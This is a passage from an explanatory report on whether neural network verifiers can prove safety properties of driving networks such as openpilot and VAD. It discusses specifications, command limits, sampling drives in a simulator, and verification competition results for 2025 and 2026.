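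VAD keeps more of the old structure. The Autoware Foundation's *design vad model* lists objects, map lines and trajectories among VAD's outputs. A specification could require that no trajectory crosses a detected object, which would rule out contradictions between the outputs. But a network that fails to detect a pedestrian and plans a trajectory through her position would still pass.

A driving command is only a few numbers, so a specification can easily set a tolerance for its curvature, as with lane estimates. With a tolerance of 0.0004 per metre, a car travelling at 30 m/s can end up 0.18 m to the side after one second and 0.72 m after two, so the choice of tolerance depends on how long an error can last. A reference command is also harder to choose than a reference box, because several commands may be safe. A car can pass a stopped van or wait behind it, and a switch between the two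 is not necessarily an error.

Some properties can be specified without labelled images. Mirroring the image and switching the setting for driving on the left or right, which was an input to the older openpilot network, should reverse the sign of the network's curvature output and leave its size roughly unchanged. This could in principle hold for every image, not only those near recorded ones. But a network that always outputs zero curvature, meaning straight ahead, satisfies the property perfectly, so it can only supplement other requirements.

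A separate program can enforce limits on the command, so they need no proof about the network. In openpilot, a microcontroller between the computer and the car blocks commands that change too quickly. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* gives the limit: full steering must take at least 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 m sideways. The checks compare values with thresholds, so they are much easier to verify than a network. But they do not take the road into account. At constant sideways acceleration, a car with 0.8 m of room on each side can leave its lane in 0.8 seconds without breaking the limit, and the driver has to intervene before then.

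### Dividing the system or simulating it

The division into two networks could help a verifier, which could first bound the 1,024 features for a set of images and then use these bounds as the input set for the second network. If only the newest frame is under attack, the other 9,216 features are constants. The second step would be similar in size to the small YOLO problem, but with attention layers. The features have no physical meaning, so engineers cannot write a contract for them in metres, as they could for a lane offset. The verifier therefore has to compute the bounds from the first network, and this step is harder because that network has 196,608 inputs and attention layers.

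A specification could also describe the result of a drive, for example that the car hits nothing. Such a specification requires a model of how the scene responds to the car, such as comma.ai's simulator. The simulator generates five frames per second of driving, with 15 steps per frame, so a seven-second drive takes at least 525 runs of a network with 2 billion parameters. A deterministic proof covering all of these runs is far beyond current verifiers.

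Sampling is practical, however. The simulator produces 12.2 frames per second on one GPU, so 8,000 drives of 35 frames take about 6.4 hours, not counting the time to run the driving network. If the car hits nothing in 8,000 independent drives, the probability of a collision per drive under the same random conditions is below 0.1%, with 99.97% confidence. But a rate of 0.1% per seven-second drive allows a collision about every two hours of driving. The result would also depend on whether the simulator generates realistic pedestrians and whether the drives start from representative scenes.

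### Will verifiers catch up?

The best evidence for optimism comes from the aircraft collision avoidance networks, a benchmark that has hardly changed since 2017. At first, verifying their original properties took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. These networks have only five inputs, so the speed-up does not transfer directly to camera networks.

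The 2026 results for image networks can be compared with those in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues. NeuralSAT serves as a control because its code apparently did not change between the two years. The table counts proofs and counterexamples together.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | NeuralSAT, 2025 | NeuralSAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small YOLO | 72 | 61 | 66 | 52 | 64 |
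| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 129 | 160 | 112 | 137 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 175 | 177 | 153 | 136 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 125 | 123 | 67 | 63 |

One year of results shows no clear progress on the CIFAR-100 networks or the small YOLO, and almost none on transformers. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN decided 31 more instances in 2026 than in 2025, but NeuralSAT, the control, also decided 25 more. The competition draws new images for some benchmarks, so the 2026 selection was probably easier. On the small YOLO, NeuralSAT improved more than α,β-CROWN did.

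Better hardware has probably helped some tools. PyRAT ran without a GPU in 2025 and with one in 2026, at the same price, and its proofs on the small YOLO rose from 40 to 50. But its result on the vision transformers fell from 83 to 70, and its developers also changed the program. The estimated 11.8 TB of memory would fill about 490 of the competition's largest GPUs. That is expensive but possible, so hardware alone does not rule out such a proof.

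AI-written tools could speed up progress more. One such tool, Vibecheck, decided 158 of the CIFAR-100 instances and 178 of the TinyImageNet instances, almost the same as α,β-CROWN. The obvious next task for an AI agent is to add missing operations, such as layer normalization or sampling at computed positions. For each operation, the agent would have to derive valid bounds and write a fast program to compute them, which it could do quickly. But supporting an operation does not guarantee tight bounds, and the worst-case hardness results apply to any program.

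Using more tools also produces more verdicts to check. On a new 50-instance benchmark for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples. These total 51, so at least one instance was credited with both a proof and a counterexample, probably because the competition tolerates near-violations.

The opposite forecast is that driving networks will grow faster than verifiers improve. Verifiers kept up with larger problems in the competition's early years, and *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that networks and specifications grew every year from 2020 to 2022. Since then, the competition's image networks have grown more slowly. VGG-16, still the largest in 2026, entered in 2022, and the small YOLO and the vision transformers date from 2023. Over a shorter period, comma.ai's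 simulator quadrupled in size and NVIDIA's driving model tripled.

However, those figures describe a simulator and a developers' model. An openpilot car's networks have to run on a smartphone processor, and comma.ai wants the driving network to stay smaller than the simulator so that it cannot exploit the simulator's flaws. The networks in such cars may therefore grow much more slowly than those in the data centre. Networks in a robotaxi with a powerful computer have more room to grow.

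The pessimistic forecast is more convincing for deterministic proofs about independent noise on several high-resolution cameras, because the memory required and the number of cases to check both grow quickly with image size. For parts with few inputs, such as openpilot's second network, the gap could close within a few years if verifiers handle attention better. Even with faster verifiers, developers would still lack a definition of a safe driving command for every scene.
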